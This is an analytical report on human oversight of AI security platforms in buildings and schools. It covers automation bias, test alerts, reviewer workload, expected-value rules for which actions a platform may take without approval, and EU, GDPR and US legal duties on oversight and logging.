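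The statistic therefore supports the modest conclusion that an owner should not rely on one person watching screens for hours. The 95% figure itself has no sound basis, and it does not measure how well people check alerts, which is a different job. Someone reviewing an alert is interrupted and has to judge one clip quickly. The main dangers are that they rush or expect the alert to be false like earlier ones.

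### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to let the reviewer decide first. The reviewer would watch the clip without a box, label or score and record what the person is holding. The software's output would appear only after that.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists responded differently to AI advice if they recorded a provisional judgement before seeing it. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore reduces the influence of good advice as well as bad. For gun alerts, this may be acceptable if a disagreement sends the clip to a second reviewer rather than cancelling the alert.

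Hiding the software's label doesn't completely hide its verdict, because a reviewer whose queue contains only gun alerts knows that the software flagged every clip as showing a possible gun. Mixing in some unflagged clips would make the reviewer's judgement more independent but add work.

### Test alerts with known answers

Airports have long inserted artificial images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A security platform could similarly insert staged clips among its alerts. In the example building, one test clip a day among 20 ordinary alerts would mean that about one alert in 21 showed a threat, instead of one in 223. This should reduce the rarity effect that Wolfe and colleagues found, provided that the clips look like real footage. The clips would also need to vary, because guards will soon recognise the same actor in the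 same corridor.

The tests also measure how often guards miss threats, which is hard to learn from real incidents because there are too few. If guards miss 6 of 60 test clips, the estimated miss rate is 10%, although the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 20%. At one clip a day, that estimate takes two months, and it would describe the team better than any individual guard.

Kenwood shows why a test clip of a gunman must never reach a principal's phone or a police dispatcher. The platform should send test clips only to reviewers, block notifications to anyone else, and reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers. Reviewers also need to know that tests exist and that they should treat every clip as real until the screen identifies it as a test.

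### How many alerts one person can review

Alerts arrive unevenly, so a reviewer needs spare time. Suppose that each review takes two minutes on average, so one person could in theory handle 30 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary a good deal, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait = (λ ÷ μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of alerts arriving per hour and μ is the number one person can review per hour.

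| Alerts an hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |

An intruder alert that waits ten minutes is nearly useless, even if the guard is busy 83% of the time and may look efficient to a manager. An owner who wants reviews to start within about a minute should plan for roughly ten alerts an hour per reviewer. The 300 alerts caused by a closed staircase would take one person ten hours to review, so the platform also needs to group alerts that share a cause.

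A limit on how many alerts a reviewer handles is only useful if someone has decided what happens to the excess. If it goes to a second person, the owner has to pay for one. If the platform clears it, alerts are dismissed without human review on the busiest days, which may be the days when something is wrong. The platform could also lock doors when no reviewer is free, but automatic lockdown raises separate questions.

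### Cancellations that reach everyone

The simplest fix for the Kenwood failure is to attach the cancellation to the alert. Anyone who opened the link after 7:06 would then have seen "cancelled, no weapon" across the video, without having to notice a second text message. Using the app, as the inspector general recommended, may achieve this, but the district should test it, because an app can also show the alert and the cancellation as separate notifications.

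A screenshot of an alert does not update when the alert is cancelled. If the principal forwarded one, as the complaint says, it would not have shown a later cancellation, however good the system's status display was. Each image could carry an incident number, the time and the words "check status before acting". The dispatcher could then look up the number in a few seconds or call the safety office. Of all these measures, the dispatcher's check would probably help most, because it works however the report arrives and there were about four minutes between the principal's report and the dispatch.

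Fewer recipients would help too. If each person has a 5% chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one of 15 recipients overlooks it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. With three recipients, it is 14%. These figures overstate the danger, because most people who overlook a cancellation will not call the police, but they show that copying people in "for awareness" adds some risk.

The argument for alerting many people immediately is that staff near the gunman in a real shooting need to know at once, and people could die during a two-minute review. One compromise is to alert only the reviewers at first, and to notify the others when a reviewer validates the alert or when three minutes pass without a decision. Under this rule, the principal at Kenwood would have received no alert. But when the gun is real, everyone else could wait up to three minutes for the alert, and a school may reasonably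 find that too long.

In a building with linked security systems, cancelling an alert also has to reach the equipment. If a guard decides that a person at the loading bay was a courier, cancelling the alert should release the corridor lock, restore the employee's card and tell any guards on their way to turn back. Otherwise the guard has to remember to do all three separately. An owner can test this by sending a clearly marked drill alert to the usual recipients, cancelling it two minutes later and, after 15 minutes, asking each recipient whether the alert is still active.

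## Which actions the platform should take without prior approval

Cancelling an alert helps only if someone can still undo what it set off. A guard can quickly reopen a corridor that was locked by mistake, but nobody can undo an officer pointing a gun at a student. So the system's owner has to decide in advance which actions the platform may take without approval. People in the industry disagree about this, partly because they have different actions in mind.

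### Speed, physical harm and rubber stamps

When Baltimore County adopted Omnilert's gun detection software in 2023, the company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, argued that detecting and verifying a gunman was not enough. He says in Jones's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* that automated response and mass communication determine "whether lives are lost or saved". According to the article, the platform can automatically lock doors, send alerts and notify the police. Matthews (2026) notes in *What is Omnilalert?* that school officials still decide whether to involve the police.

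Other vendors make the same case for ordinary buildings. David Marsh of Robotic Assistance Devices, which sells autonomous monitoring, writes in *Solving Response With Agentic AI* that AI products that wait for human review give "a smarter queue, not a faster response". Steve Reinharz, who runs the company, argues in Crumley (2025), *Agentive AI Reshapes Security*, that the industry should compare AI's errors with the errors people already make. That comparison is fair, but he gives no error rate for either.

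Security Today's *How Agentic AI Will Shape the Autonomous SOC at Scale* (2026), a sponsored article promoting Motorola Solutions' Operator, says that 63% to 99% of security alerts are false in some industries. That is a good reason to filter alerts before they reach a guard, but a poor reason to let the platform act on them without approval, because every false alert that gets through the filter becomes a false action. The article also says that humans "can always override commands", but they can't undo a police visit as they can a lock command.

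In *AI agents in physical security*, Martin Zugec and Evgeny Goncharov, of the cybersecurity companies Bitdefender and Kaspersky, say AI should only advise and a person should make the final decision. Zugec says that a mistake in a building means "a locked door, a blind camera, a gap in coverage". They are talking mainly about cyberattacks on security equipment, where the automatic response might be to disconnect a hacked door controller. Zugec doesn't think the objection is permanent. He attributes it more to poor records of which devices a building has and who owns them than to any weakness in the AI.

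Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace industry, gives another reason to reject step-by-step approval in *The Authority Gap*, published in ASIS International's *Security Management* in May 2026. He argues that people can't check software that handles thousands of data points a second, so their approval becomes a rubber stamp that adds delay and a false sense of security. He would have people set limits for AI agents and audit their reasoning instead. He offers no measurements, and he is writing about factories and supply chains. A guard can still examine each of 20 alerts a day, but would soon stop looking if every saved video clip needed approval.

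Brian Allen, a lawyer who advises boards on technology, says in Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward* that a human in the loop isn't enough unless the company has worked out where that person gets involved, why there, and what should make them intervene.

### What it is worth to act on an alert

Allen's questions can be answered partly with numbers. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, the average result over many similar cases. The test uses how often each misses a failure or reacts to a harmless event, how common failures are, and what right and wrong decisions are worth. A simpler version of the test is enough here.

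Suppose an alert is real with probability p. Acting on a real alert brings a benefit B, acting on a false one costs C, and doing nothing counts as zero. Acting beats doing nothing if:

pB > (1 − p)C

For the badge alerts in the example building, one in 223 of which is real, B has to be more than 222 times C.

Now add a reviewer who is always right. Each review costs h, and the delay loses a share d of the benefit. Reviewing first is worth p(1 − d)B − h per alert, while acting at once is worth pB − (1 − p)C. Review is therefore better than immediate action if:

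(1 − p)C > pdB + h

The left side is the loss from the false actions that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the loss from the delay and the reviewer's time. Fraser and Marsh are in effect claiming that d is large, and Zugec is in effect claiming that C is large.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer approves a share f of the false alerts and rejects a share m of the real ones, the condition becomes:

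(1 − p)(1 − f)C > pB(d + m − dm) + h

Wrong approvals reduce the left side, and wrong rejections increase the right side. A reviewer who approves everything, Tidwell's rubber stamp, has an f of 1, so the left side is zero and review can never be worthwhile.

Buyers rarely see f or m. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes, whose analysts passed the clarinet image, has released little data on accuracy. The company did tell KTNV, for *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, that it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts in the calendar year and that more than 160 of them, or about one in 25, led police to apprehend someone. This ratio is only a rough guide to p after review, because police may apprehend someone who has no gun.

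### Five actions in the example building

The platform in the example building could respond to a suspicious badge event in five ways, listed from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if the alert is false | Cost of waiting two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the video | Yes, by deleting it | A little storage and some loss of privacy | None |
| Call a guard to the screen | Yes | Two minutes of the guard's time | Small |
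| Refuse one badge | Yes, except for the time lost | One employee stuck at a door | Large, because the person is already inside |
| Lock a wing | Yes, except for the disruption | Dozens of people unable to get back to their desks | Large, because the intruder may be past the inner doors |
| Call armed police | Only until they arrive | Officers may handcuff or shoot someone | Depends on how far away they are |

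Ranking the actions by the harm they could do gives the same order, but ranking them by the harm of waiting for approval gives a different one. Waiting does the most harm when the platform needs to refuse a badge or lock a wing, so these two actions are the hard cases.

The next table puts hypothetical values on each action. A review takes two minutes of a guard's time and costs $1. The last three columns show the average value per alert, compared with doing nothing. The fallible reviewer approves 5% of false alerts and rejects 5% of real ones.

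| Action | B | C | d | Act at once | Perfect reviewer first | Fallible reviewer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the video | $100 | $0.01 | 0% | +$0.44 | −$0.55 | −$0.57 |
| Call a guard | $1,000 | $1 | 10% | +$3.49 | +$3.04 | +$2.78 |
| Refuse one badge | $5,000 | $20 | 60% | +$2.51 | +$7.97 | +$6.52 |
| Lock a wing | $20,000 | $1,000 | 60% | −$906 | +$35 | −$17 |
| Call armed police | $50,000 | $50,000 | 20% | −$49,552 | +$178 | −$2,319 |

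The platform should save the video and call a guard without prior approval. There is no point in reviewing an alert before calling a guard, because the guard is called to review it. When a single badge is involved, a quick check by a person is better than an immediate refusal, even though the reviewer can make mistakes.

Locking a wing or calling the police on a badge alert is a bad idea without review, and it is still a bad idea with review if the reviewer approves 5% of false alerts. Locking the wing is worthwhile only if the reviewer approves fewer than about 3% of them. A guard who thinks a badge alert is real should therefore normally look for more evidence, such as live video of the person, before doing either.

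Other values would change the figures but probably not the order, because the gaps at the bottom of the table are so wide. The answer is most sensitive to p. If a camera check raises it to one in 13, as in the earlier example, refusing the badge at once becomes better than reviewing first, because delay now costs $231 per alert and false refusals only $18. Locking the wing at once then costs almost the same as reviewing first. An owner should therefore set the platform's authority for each combination of action and type of evidence, since a rule such as "the platform may lock doors" is too broad.

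Some products already cover most of this range. *Risk vs. Reward* describes a system from the vendor Verkada that automatically plays a recorded warning to an intruder, follows it with a message about the person's clothes or bag, and can then notify the police. Playing the messages is about as harmless as calling a guard, while calling the police is at the other end of the table. An owner can allow one without the other. Pavion, which installs security systems, claims that AI platforms also start lockdowns without human involvement.

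### When seconds matter

B is much larger for a gun alert. Suppose one gun alert in 100 is real, which is generous for Baltimore County, and that if there is a gunman, either locking the wing or calling the police at once is worth $10 million. With the same C as before, reviewing the alert before calling the police is better unless the delay loses more than about half of the benefit. For locking the wing, review is better only if the delay loses less than 1%. The same alert can therefore justify locking the wing automatically but having a person review the alert before the police are called.

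The known timings support this. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that ZeroEyes' whole process, from the image through human validation to sending officers, is said to take less than five seconds. If so, and if police arrive two minutes after dispatch, as they did at Kenwood, the process adds only about 4% to their arrival time, while a two-minute review would double that arrival time.

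At Antioch High School in Nashville, a student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. Police could not have arrived in that time, even if the system had called them without waiting for human review. A lock that closes in a second might protect the people behind it, so attacks this fast support automatic locks much more than automatic police calls. Omnilert says the gun at Antioch was never in view of a camera running its software, so the system would not have triggered either action.

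According to *Risk vs. Reward*, police arrived at the Louvre 30 seconds after the thieves had left in October 2025, and some security leaders said that AI could have stopped the theft. The delay came from detection rather than approval, because the control room had too few screens and guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right camera feed. An alert that brought up the feed immediately would have saved most of that time, even if a guard had then spent 30 seconds looking at it.

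The case for automatic locks on gun alerts is weaker than it looks because the $10 million assumes that the system would reduce the harm. Undark found little to no empirical evidence that AI weapon detection has prevented a school shooting. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that a system in one district identified six real firearms, but those detections don't show that it prevented a shooting.

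The calculation also treats each alert separately. If Baltimore County has 12 false gun alerts a day across its 165 schools, as the students' lawyer claims, automatic locking would shut down part of each school about once every two weeks. Staff would soon prop doors open or ignore the lockdowns, so C would rise and B would fall with each false alert.

### Designs between automatic action and approval

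An owner can also let the platform act at once but have the action lapse unless a person confirms it. For example, the platform refuses a badge immediately, and the refusal ends after two minutes if no guard has confirmed it. The employee at the inner corridor door would have waited two minutes instead of nine. If this cuts the cost of a wrong refusal from $20 to $5, refusing at once is worth about $17 per alert, more than twice as much as reviewing first, provided that guards confirm correct refusals within the two minutes.

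Putting a time limit on a refusal creates a new weakness, because a thief may only have to wait for it to expire or have an accomplice keep the guard busy. The platform must also not renew the refusal without new evidence, since it could then extend the refusal indefinitely. The design works only for actions that someone can undo.

Under a delay with a veto, the platform announces what it is about to do, then does it unless someone objects. Fire codes have long allowed a version of this, called the positive alarm sequence. In the sequence described in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies*, trained staff have 15 seconds after a detector activates to acknowledge the signal, then up to 180 seconds to investigate. The alarm sounds throughout the building if nobody acknowledges the signal, if nobody resets the system in time, or if a second detector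 activates.

The sequence prevents needless evacuations without relying on anyone to start a necessary one. It suits fire because an unnecessary evacuation does little harm compared with an unannounced fire. With badge alerts, however, locking a wing unnecessarily does more harm than failing to lock it when the alert is real. If the building has 20 false alerts a day and guards fail to answer one in 20, a platform using the same sequence would wrongly lock a wing once a day on average, mostly when the guards were busiest.

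Rietz (2017), in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, adds two warnings that apply here. Designers should not stack one delay on another, and an owner whose system keeps raising nuisance alarms should repair it rather than delay the alarms. He notes that a theatre can use the sequence during performances, when trained staff are present, and switch it off when the building is empty. A platform could likewise switch its delays on and off according to the guards' roster.

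Two-person approval suits actions that are rare, serious and not urgent, such as switching off a camera or giving someone permanent access to the server room. A standard US government security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, recommends it against insider threats and suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. The control also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring it where public safety needs an immediate response. Two approvers also reject more legitimate requests than one. If each wrongly rejects 5%, about 10% fail. At night, there may be no second person to ask.

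Limiting how many doors the platform may change at once reduces the damage from unforeseen mistakes. Sam Tyner-Monroe, a technology adviser quoted in *Risk vs. Reward*, describes how an early error can grow as an agent makes successive decisions and acts on them. Suppose the platform may lock at most five of the building's 200 doors in any ten minutes without approval. A faulty update could then disrupt one corridor but not the whole building. The time limit is necessary because, without it, 40 commands of five doors each would lock all 200.

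In a real attack, the platform would too soon reach the limit on how many doors it can lock without approval, and an intruder who knew about the limit could use it up by triggering alerts elsewhere. The limit should therefore apply only to the platform, and a guard who presses the lockdown button should be able to lock every door at once.

The last option is a trial period in which the platform only recommends. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a trial that served its purpose. Hempfield Area High School tested a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to detect concealed weapons, and hoped for 95% accuracy. The system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the superintendent said the result was "not near 95%". The school switched it off, kept its walk-through detector and will get a refund. Because the system was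 still in testing, its errors harmed the school far less than they would have in daily use.

A 90-day trial in the example building would produce about 1,800 false badge alerts, enough to measure how often the platform would have locked the wrong door. It would produce only about nine real incidents, too few to measure how many the platform misses. Guards may go along with a wrong recommendation, which makes the platform look better than it is, so someone should independently check a sample of the cases. The owner should repeat at least part of the trial after a major model update.

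Tidwell proposes a similar path for AI agents, starting with an inventory of agents and moving through recommendations and limited autonomy to independent work. *Risk vs. Reward* quotes another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, who advises starting with an agent that has few tools and permissions. In a building, the platform could start by saving video and calling guards, then move on to temporarily refusing badges if the trial results support it, though it may never need the authority to call the police without approval.

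### When the person with the override is the threat

All these designs rely on the person who approves or overrides being honest. A dishonest guard could veto a lock while an accomplice walks through, dismiss the alert about it, or start a lockdown at one end of the building to draw colleagues away from the other. A search found no documented case of anyone misusing an override on an AI security platform this way, though such misuse could easily look like an ordinary mistake. In the Security Executive Council's *Security Barometer Results*, a poll about AI in physical security, some respondents worried about AI-enabled insider threats, and others about too much reliance on AI without human review.

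Each extra approval makes an override harder to misuse but also harder to use in an emergency. A sensible compromise depends on what the override does. One person acting alone should always be able to release people from a locked area, and no approval step may interfere with the exits that building codes protect. Unlocking the server room or cancelling an intruder alert for a restricted area could require a second person, preferably one who works somewhere else. This safeguard fails if the two people collude, as the two culprits do in the Oslo test scenario.

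For the many overrides in between, a check afterwards is less of a burden than approval beforehand. The override takes effect immediately, and the platform sends the guard's name, the door and a short video clip to a supervisor who is not on that shift. The guard adds a one-line reason. The supervisor can then look for patterns across overrides, such as a guard repeatedly cancelling alerts at the same door shortly before stock goes missing. This won't prevent an initial theft, but it makes stealing again much riskier for the guard.

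## What the law requires on oversight and records

An owner can choose between trial periods, time limits and second approvers for most of a platform's actions, but the law partly dictates the choice for some functions. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Most functions of an ordinary office platform are not in that class, so an owner first has to work out which ones, if any, count as high-risk under the Act.

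### How the EU sorts a platform's functions

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The intended purpose is what the vendor states in its manuals, technical documents and sales material. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read the list. They were still a draft in November 2026, so details may change.

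Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Act exempts listed systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Building a baseline of each employee's movements is probably profiling, so a system that does this would not qualify for the exemption.

Linking systems can also bring more of them into the class. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as one system, including AI agents that work through linked actions. A vendor therefore could not avoid the duties by selling face matching and automatic door locking as two products. A fan optimiser on the same platform would stay outside the class if it is genuinely separable.

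| Function | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras compare passing faces with a stored list | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | They identify people who take no active part |
| A door reader checks a cardholder's face | No | The person steps up to it to get in |
| Cameras follow someone wearing a red scarf | No | Clothing is not biometric data |
| A badge baseline serves only to protect property | No | The draft excludes this purpose |
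| The same baseline also rates employees' punctuality | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | It monitors workers' behaviour |
| Cameras guard the perimeter of an electricity company designated as critical | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | They protect the infrastructure itself |
| AI detects a person between closing lift doors | Probably, from 2 August 2028 | It is a safety component of a lift |

### Faces at the door and faces in the corridor

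The Act's term for the first row is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data (such as face, voice or gait) with a reference database. People are not actively involved just because a sign tells them there are cameras.

Annex III expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a reader that compares an employee's face with the template stored on her card. The Act's recitals justify the exclusion on the grounds that these systems affect people's rights less than remote systems, which can process the faces of many people who have not chosen to take part.

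The draft goes further and says that remote identification also excludes a reader that compares the face at a restricted entrance with everyone on the list of permitted people. It is less clear about readers that also check a blacklist. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport photo and, at the same time, with a criminal database counts as remote identification, but a stadium entrance that checks for banned visitors does not. An office reader that looks for dismissed employees resembles both. One way to reconcile the examples is to ask whether the list is used only to decide who gets in, but the draft does not state this test.

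The example of a "smart corridor" is harder to defend. Cameras scan people as they walk through, and guards or automatic doors stop anyone who has not registered. The Commission reasons that registered people take part actively, but it does not explain why the same would be true of unregistered people, whose faces are also scanned.

A face reader outside the high-risk class must still comply with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

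### When a security baseline becomes staff monitoring

Annex III also covers AI that monitors or evaluates the performance and behaviour of workers. The European Commission counts punctuality and adherence to workplace rules as behaviour. On that reading, a baseline that records when each employee usually leaves would be covered, but the draft excludes systems used "purely and exclusively" for medical and safety reasons or to protect property and company assets.

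The exclusion therefore depends on what else the owner does with the data. A platform that uses leaving times only to detect stolen cards remains excluded, but it probably loses the exclusion if the personnel department starts asking for a list of people who leave early. Under Article 25 of the Act, an owner who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk also takes on the vendor's legal duties, which few building owners could meet.

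Software that looks for dishonest employees is a borderline case. The draft names "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour, but such software also protects company assets. An owner who might discipline people based on its scores should assume the software is high-risk.

The Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, so a camera feature that labels employees as angry or nervous needs legal advice before anyone switches it on.

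### Power stations, data centres and lifts

Security cameras can also be high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the draft, it applies only to organisations that an EU country has formally identified as critical, which would leave out almost every office building. A large data centre could be included. One of the Commission's examples is AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

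The draft is inconsistent about security equipment. It lists AI cameras, radar and drone control for the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk. But it says that components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties are not safety components, and intruders are third parties. It excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, although elsewhere it accepts detection as a safety function. The draft also predates the final text of the 2026 amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which calls for a "targeted" notion of a safety component, so the final guidelines may be narrower.

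For lifts and other regulated products, the system must be a safety component and the product must need an outside safety assessment. Under the European Commission's chapter on products, a component qualifies if its purpose is safety or if its failure could endanger people or property. False alerts, missed events, drift and delays can all count as failures. AI that only schedules heating around people's habits is not a safety component if the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

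### What people must be able to do

The 2026 amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems but, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, did not change their substance. Article 14 requires vendors to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

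A guard can reverse one of the system's outputs by unlocking a corridor, whereas a stop button halts the whole system. The Act does not specify what a safe state is for a door. Building codes determine what happens to people trying to leave, but the owner and the vendor have to agree on what happens to people trying to enter. A reasonable default would be to return every door to the last permissions a named person approved.

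Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard on its own, because training did not protect the doctors in the experiment by Qazi and colleagues. An owner should therefore also use test alerts.

The rule for remote biometric identification is much stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. A platform therefore may not automatically lock a door when a camera recognises a banned person, and a lone guard may not stop that person based on the match. The guard can still act on other grounds, such as a missing badge.

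### Logs, and the building owner's duties

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article leaves open most of what the records must contain, so a vendor might comply without storing everything an auditor would need to explain why a door was locked.

The law sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. A shared login such as "desk1" would not meet the last requirement.

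Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is usually the building's owner or an employer in it. The deployer has to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and report to the vendor and the authorities if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
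- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

A six-month retention period would have kept the logs long enough for the complaint about the corridor door, which arrived after six weeks. The duty covers only the system's logs, so routine video could still be deleted after 30 days. If the vendor holds the logs in its own cloud, Article 19 requires the vendor to keep them for at least six months too.

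Article 26's requirement that overseers receive "support" somewhat protects them against fatigue and bad incentives, which Sterz and colleagues identify as reasons oversight fails. But the article does not limit how many alerts one guard may receive or how long a shift may last.

Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right applies to most Annex III systems, but not to those for critical infrastructure.

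### Two dates and an exemption for older systems

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, which include those used for remote biometric identification, staff monitoring and critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028.

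One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give vendors a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that the new dates will not move automatically if the other standards are late.

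A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this test applies to each type and model. This suggests that a platform installed in a building in 2028 could still be exempt if the vendor was already selling the same model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since.

The rule is hard to apply to software that changes all the time. Relearning a baseline every night probably doesn't change the system's design, but adding an agent that can send lock commands probably does. Many vendor updates fall in between. To know when the exemption ends, an owner needs a dated list of updates and what each one changed.

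### When an algorithm refuses a badge

The GDPR applies to any platform that handles personal data, whether or not it is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When the platform refused the employee's card at the inner corridor door, no person took part, so the decision was solely automated, but it is less clear that its effect on the employee was significant.

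In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities consider whether a decision considerably affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. A nine-minute wait in a corridor probably doesn't meet the threshold. A refusal that costs a cleaner a night's pay is closer to meeting it, and an automatic suspension that keeps her out of work for two weeks very likely does. Repeated short refusals might also meet it when taken together, which matters for night staff because they receive more of the false alerts.

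A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a guard clicks "approve". The guidelines require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a platform's recommendation to suspend a badge could itself count as the decision if the guard nearly always agrees.

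If Article 22 applies, the owner may automate the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees can rarely refuse freely. If the owner relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. When a badge is refused, for example, an intercom beside the door could connect the person to someone able to restore access.

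The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The employee could therefore receive the earlier calculation, which showed that her score would have been 0.23 instead of 0.75 without the camera signal.

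These rules may change, because a second part of the Digital Omnibus reopens the GDPR. *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, 2026) describes that part as still under negotiation.

### Rite Aid and Evolv

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and two of its cases concern the kind of technology that security platforms use.

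In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition in hundreds of shops without reasonable safeguards. From 2012 to 2020 the system compared customers with images of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to matches. According to the complaint, staff followed, searched or accused people after false matches, and Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. In five days the system matched a single stored image more than 900 times, in over 130 shops across the country. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled.

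The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later used a similar biometric system, it would have to test it beforehand and at least once a year, under conditions like those in its shops. It would also have to train the operators, tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match, and stop using the system if it could not control the risks. These terms bound only Rite Aid, but they indicate what the regulator considers reasonable.

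The FTC's November 2024 case against Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools and other venues, was about advertising. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement prohibited misleading claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour savings and test results, and required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It did not require a human reviewer or a decision log.

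The FTC finalised a similar order in January 2025 against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security products. The FTC said the company could not support its claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias. All three cases came after the products were in use, so they give an owner less guidance than a rule would. Private lawsuits, such as the one over the false gun alert at Kenwood High School, have the same limitation.

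### State laws on faces and firing

Illinois regulates face readers more strictly than the AI Act does. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company generally needs a person's written release before it scans their face geometry or fingerprint, and must publish a schedule for destroying the data. The law makes no exception for a reader that only confirms a cardholder's identity. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent, or $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional.

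California has concentrated on decisions about workers. In 2026 its legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, which would bar employers from firing or disciplining employees on the basis of AI alone. According to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a person would have to review and corroborate such a decision if an automated system was the primary evaluator. Employees would have a right to know that AI was used and could ask for the data behind the decision. The California Senate approved the bill 28 to 10 and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. He had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he considered its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

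Suppose the bill is in force, a platform in California flags a night cleaner 50 times in a year, as in the earlier example, and her employer wants to dismiss her for suspicious behaviour. A manager who reads the 50 scores and signs the dismissal letter has reviewed the decision but hardly corroborated it, because all 50 alerts could come from one baseline that fits night workers badly. Her duty roster or the saved video would be independent evidence and might well show that she was doing her job. As described, the bill does not appear to cover the refused badge itself, unless the employer uses the refusal as discipline.

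Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated systems used in employment decisions for at least four years. A company that normally deletes harmless alerts after a few months would need to keep any that played a part in disciplining an employee.

### Systems that fall between the rules

A typical office platform could avoid nearly all the specific duties on oversight and logging. Suppose it reads cards instead of faces, tracks intruders by their clothing, uses its baseline only to protect property and runs in a building that no government has designated as critical. Under the Commission's draft, it would not be high-risk, even if it locks doors without human approval. The GDPR would still apply in Europe, and so would the building codes that protect exits.

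Gun detection may be the most serious omission. The draft treats detecting suspicious objects as object recognition, which does not involve biometric data. The education entries in Annex III cover student monitoring only during tests. Another entry covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, but a detector that only notifies the police probably does neither. A European school could therefore install a system like the one at Kenwood without having to meet Articles 12 or 14.

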